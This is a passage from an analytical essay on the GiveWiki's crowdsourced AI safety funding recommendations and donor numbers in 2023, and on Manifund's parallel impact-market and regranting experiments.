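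In *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, published on 7 December, Drescher (2023) counted 220 donors to 88 projects. Only 36 of those donors had entered their own donations or sent her the details. For the rest, she relied on public records, including grants from Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the defunct Future Fund.

Another large source was the Donations List Website, created by Vipul Naik. It tracks donations that people and foundations have made public or agreed to share, according to Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*. Manifund, which also used the site for its collection of grant records in 2026, cautions at Naik's request that his data are preliminary and not fully vetted.

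These sources favour large funders because those are the funders that publish their grants. This is why Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund led the donor ranking, which could include donors who didn't know that the platform existed.

The Simon Institute, for example, had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* entry. Drescher's imported data included both funders' grants. With these two backers on record, the institute could probably also get past the 90% rule, whereas a small project with one large grant and donations from a dozen unregistered friends could not.

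The December post's top three recommendations were FAR AI, the Simon Institute and the Alignment Research Center. The third was formally for the centre's theoretical work, but some of the donations behind it were made before the centre separated that work from its testing of AI models, so Drescher advised readers to treat it as a recommendation of the whole centre. She said that all three recommendations were heavily influenced by grants from funds, and basically indicated which projects were popular with grantmakers close to effective altruism.

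This result is awkward for a platform meant to find what large funders miss. A donor who followed the top three would mostly have added money to projects that professional grantmakers had already funded. The advice might still have been good, since those grantmakers spend far more time on their choices than most donors can, but a donor could get the same advice by reading their lists of grants.

For donors who wanted something else, Drescher suggested Pour Demain (a Swiss policy organisation), the Center for Reducing Suffering, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which each had 209 points. Professional grantmakers had given them little or no help, or at least accounted for less than half of their support. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, Open Philanthropy had 29% of the influence on the score, Tallinn had 10%, and seven other donors shared the remaining 61%. These suggestions are closer to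 the original plan than the top three are, and their four-point gap from first place was too small to matter.

Drescher said the 22 projects in the cluster at the top of the list were probably close in quality, with the tenth hardly worse than the first. She found this plausible because so much about AI safety is uncertain that large differences would have made her suspicious. Her own evaluators faced the same uncertainty but gave FAR AI 18 times as many credits as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Both still scored more than 200 points. The scores may therefore be close more because the formula deliberately reduces the differences between donors than because the projects are similar.

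There was little information about the projects below the 22, and only 33 of the 88 projects had a support score that did not round to zero. Drescher wrote the recommendations for people who do not know the field. Anyone who knew particular experts and trusted them more than the average was better off looking up what those experts had funded, if they were on the site.

Donors also couldn't tell from the site which projects still needed money. Drescher had written in her FAQ that the team asked projects to publish their fundraising goals, and that donors should ask if a project hadn't. Both sets of recommendations included advice to readers to check that a project was still raising funds.

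The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, had more than 200 points of support on the November list. By the institute's own account, the university's philosophy faculty had put a freeze on the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. A record of past grants would not show such a freeze, however well the grants were weighted. For 2024, Drescher planned to address this by ranking only projects that entered a fundraising goal and updated it regularly.

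## How much the platform was used, and how it ended

The recommendations could only help a project if donors followed them. The team asked interested people for their name, email address and approximate yearly donation budget, and published the combined budget to show founders and scouts that such donors existed. The total rose throughout 2023, but far fewer people supplied the donation records that the scores depended on.

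| Date in 2023 | Expressed budget | Interested donors | Active participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | about $200,000, plus $50,000 firmly committed by Greg Colbourn | not stated | not stated |
| 1 October | $391,000 | 38 | not stated |
| 28 October | $614,401 | about 50 | 14 users who wanted to inform the recommendations |
| 11 November | $700,000 | not stated | not stated |
| 7 December | over $700,000 | over 50 | 36 donors who had supplied their own records |

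In May, Drescher added the two sums and invited scouts to move "up to $250,000", but only Colbourn's $50,000 had been promised. She called the rest "far from committed" because the donors might well prefer projects that were not on the site.

The budgets also covered everything a donor expected to give in a year. Much of this money would probably have gone to charity anyway, so the platform could only improve where it went. In late October, Drescher told prospective scouts that their records might redirect some of the $614,000, probably less than 10%.

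Because the team published only totals, outsiders can't tell how evenly the money was spread among donors. Between 1 and 28 October, the total grew by about $223,000 and the number of donors by about 12. If all the growth came from new donors, they averaged about $18,600 each, compared with $10,300 for the first 38. One or two wealthy people could account for most of that increase.

The two counts of active participants measure different things, so they don't show that participation more than doubled in six weeks. The 36 donors in December included people who had sent Drescher a list of past gifts for her to enter, and some of them may never have used the site again. Only 22 of the 92 donors with a positive score appeared publicly, which limited the choice for anyone who wanted to copy a particular donor's giving.

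There was little competition for the top places. In May a score of just over 200 was enough for the top ten, and in the autumn Drescher was still telling audiences that newcomers could easily get in. She had planned to introduce play-money credits once the site had about 100 monthly active users, but her November and December posts don't include a figure for monthly users.

The reaction on the EA Forum doesn't suggest a growing audience either. Drescher's list of posts there shows 58 points (a measure of readers' votes) for the May announcement, and between 11 and 28 for each of the four posts about the platform between October and December. Two of those four drew no comments. This is weak evidence, since people can use a site without voting on its announcements.

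### From budgets to donations

In October, Drescher guessed that a tenth of the $391,000 would actually be donated. That meant $39,100 for roughly 50 projects, or about $780 each, but she didn't expect an even split. The top projects might receive $10,000 or more, and those at the bottom nothing. If three projects had received $10,000 each, the other 47 would have shared $9,100, or less than $200 apiece. She thought some founders might assume that only the top three or so would get enough to matter.

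Drescher thought these sums were too small to persuade founders to design feedback surveys or ask speakers for permission to share recordings with the evaluators. Such evidence would have made the ratings more reliable, which might have attracted more donors.

She hoped to strengthen the incentive by attracting over 100 donors with a combined budget of more than $1 million. By December the team had about half that many donors and 70% of that amount. But the number of projects had grown faster than the budget. A tenth of $700,000, divided among the 106 projects that were raising money in November, is about $660 each, less than in October. Even a tenth of $1 million would have been only about $940 each.

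All of these figures depend on the 10% guess. The team could test it because donors who registered a gift could state whose recommendation they had followed, and in December Drescher asked readers to select the platform's ranking if it had guided them. GoodX does not appear to have published a total, so how much money the platform influenced is unknown.

Such a total would have been hard to interpret anyway. It would have missed donors who took the advice without registering their gifts, and included some who would have chosen the same project without help. The sum of all the gifts on the site would be even less useful, because most of the records were of grants by foundations and other donors, which the team had imported from public sources.

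Colbourn's $50,000 is the money most likely to have actually been donated. He had set it aside for projects seeking a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. When Drescher announced the funding, Colbourn was already in touch with some early efforts and was also using the site to look for others. It therefore seems likely that he gave some of the money, but there is no known public account of what it paid for. The Campaign for AI Safety fitted his purpose and came seventh in the autumn evaluation with 579 credits, but this doesn't show that he funded it.

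Colbourn looked for other ways to pay for this work. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, he proposed a group of donors who would pool their assessments of projects and each be expected to contribute $100,000. After seeing one another's evaluations, members could change how much they gave or withdraw. A dozen members would have brought more money than all the donors on GoodX's form combined, and could have discussed the projects directly instead of relying on a score. A reader later asked Colbourn whether he had gone ahead with it.

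### After December 2023

Late in 2023 Drescher was still making plans for the platform. She wrote in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* that the next evaluation would use only credits, and she considered requesting or estimating the projects' costs. She also raised the possibility of separate GiveWikis for other fields. She invited grantmakers at existing funds to take applications through the site, which would have spared applicants another form.

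The last post about the platform in Drescher's list is the recommendations of 7 December. She did not post again until August 2025, twenty months later, when she wrote about legal rights for AI systems, donations to people in Gaza and the psychological roots of tyranny. Her later posts were about mental health chatbots and the welfare of wild animals.

No closing announcement has turned up, though the team may have told users through its newsletter or Discord server. It is also unclear when the site stopped working or stopped receiving new data.

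In one 2026 version of her forum profile, Drescher was developing a mental health product on top of Gemini, Google's AI model, to supplement ordinary therapy. In another version from that year, she was looking for grantmaking roles and wrote that she had "previously" launched a "crowdsourced, market-based charity evaluator". Together with the long silence, this wording suggests that she had moved on. It doesn't prove that the site had closed, because "previously" refers only to the launch, and she still described in the present tense how the evaluator finds projects that need less than $100,000.

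She gave no reason in either version. The loss of the two early funders in November 2022 can't be the whole explanation, because most of the growth in projects and interested donors came afterwards. GoodX was still seeking investors in October 2023, and it is unclear whether it found any. Drescher seems to have kept her faith in the idea, since the later profile lists retroactive funding among the methods she would like to use in future work.

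### Manifund's parallel attempt

Manifund's history is better documented. Its parent charity received $500,000 from the Future Fund around April 2022, originally to let traders on the prediction site Manifold donate their winnings. GoodX had also interested Scott Alexander in impact markets, and he then suggested running a round of small grants as a market, with forecasting projects as the test case. One of Manifund's founders and a colleague, Rachel Weinberg, built the first version of the site in under two weeks.

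*What happened to impact markets*, the founder's retrospective, says that the team had nothing to do for six months after the first investments, because nobody could judge the grantees' work until it was finished. GoodX avoided much of this delay by letting donors import gifts from earlier years, so it had a ranking before any of its newer projects had finished.

During the wait, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would take up regranting, in which a funder gives selected people a budget to grant at their own discretion. He introduced the team to a willing donor in mid-2023, and regranting became one of Manifund's main activities, alongside a public site where anyone could apply for a grant.

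GoodX also used the word "regrantor", but its regrantors had no budget. They gave their own money and hoped that others would copy them. Manifund's regranting budget had reached $5.2 million by 2026, according to *When you donate can matter more than where*. That total covers about three years, so it isn't directly comparable with the $700,000 that GoodX's donors expected to give in one year. More importantly, Manifund's regrantors could decide where the money went, while a scout on the GiveWiki could only try to influence other people's decisions.

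The retrospective probably dates from 2026, since its author mentions in the comments very large grants to Resolution, an AI safety non-profit that received $160 million that year. He had recently offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were speaking, but nobody signed up.

He conceded that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small trials had failed. Few people have the skills of a good angel investor, and organising a market takes a lot of work for a few small grants. Manifund's experience doesn't explain what happened to GoodX, which had stopped using certificates well before its posts about the platform ended. The founder still considered impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and he thought language models might make unusual assets cheaper to price.

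He also suggested a simpler route, in which charitable founders set up ordinary companies. In the earlier example, Ivan would buy shares in Alice's company. If her work turned out well, Reto could pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price, and Ivan would profit as a shareholder. Lawyers already know how to divide the proceeds, so founders would avoid much of the work of inventing a new kind of contract.

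But shares would not remove the incentive for harmful gambles. People can sue a company for some kinds of harm, but its shareholders normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. The change also would not help the many AI safety groups that are already non-profits and have no shares to sell.

For those groups, Manifund began calculating what early donations would be worth if they had been investments. One of its examples, in *When you donate can matter more than where*, is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that raised $599,700 in 2023. Some of its staff later helped to found Resolution. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million, those donations would be worth $32 million, or 53 times the original amount. On this basis, Manifund values its own $143,000 stake at $7.6 million, which is more than its regranting budget.

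The result depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess. If Timaeus deserved less than about 14% of the credit, the stake would be worth less than the $5.2 million budget. The calculation also treats a large grant as proof of large impact, but the funder could have been wrong about Resolution. No one has offered to pay Manifund the $7.6 million.

A LessWrong commenter on the retrospective argued that most of the work an impact market rewards would have happened anyway, and that people have little incentive to do good work if they can't be sure someone will pay for it. GoodX had run into both problems in its 2022 contest and its search for certificate buyers.

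The commenter suggested limiting a market to a small group, such as the graduates of one fellowship, or giving the best grantees extra money to use as they wished. Manifund's founder liked both ideas but thought a narrow enough market was just a prize. He added that large funders were already giving successful organisations generous sums, though ideally the early donors would be repaid too.

The third suggestion was to let promising projects apply for generous payment for work they had already done. The founder was willing to help, but Manifund had made only small payments of this kind and had little money of its own, so someone else would have to provide the funds.
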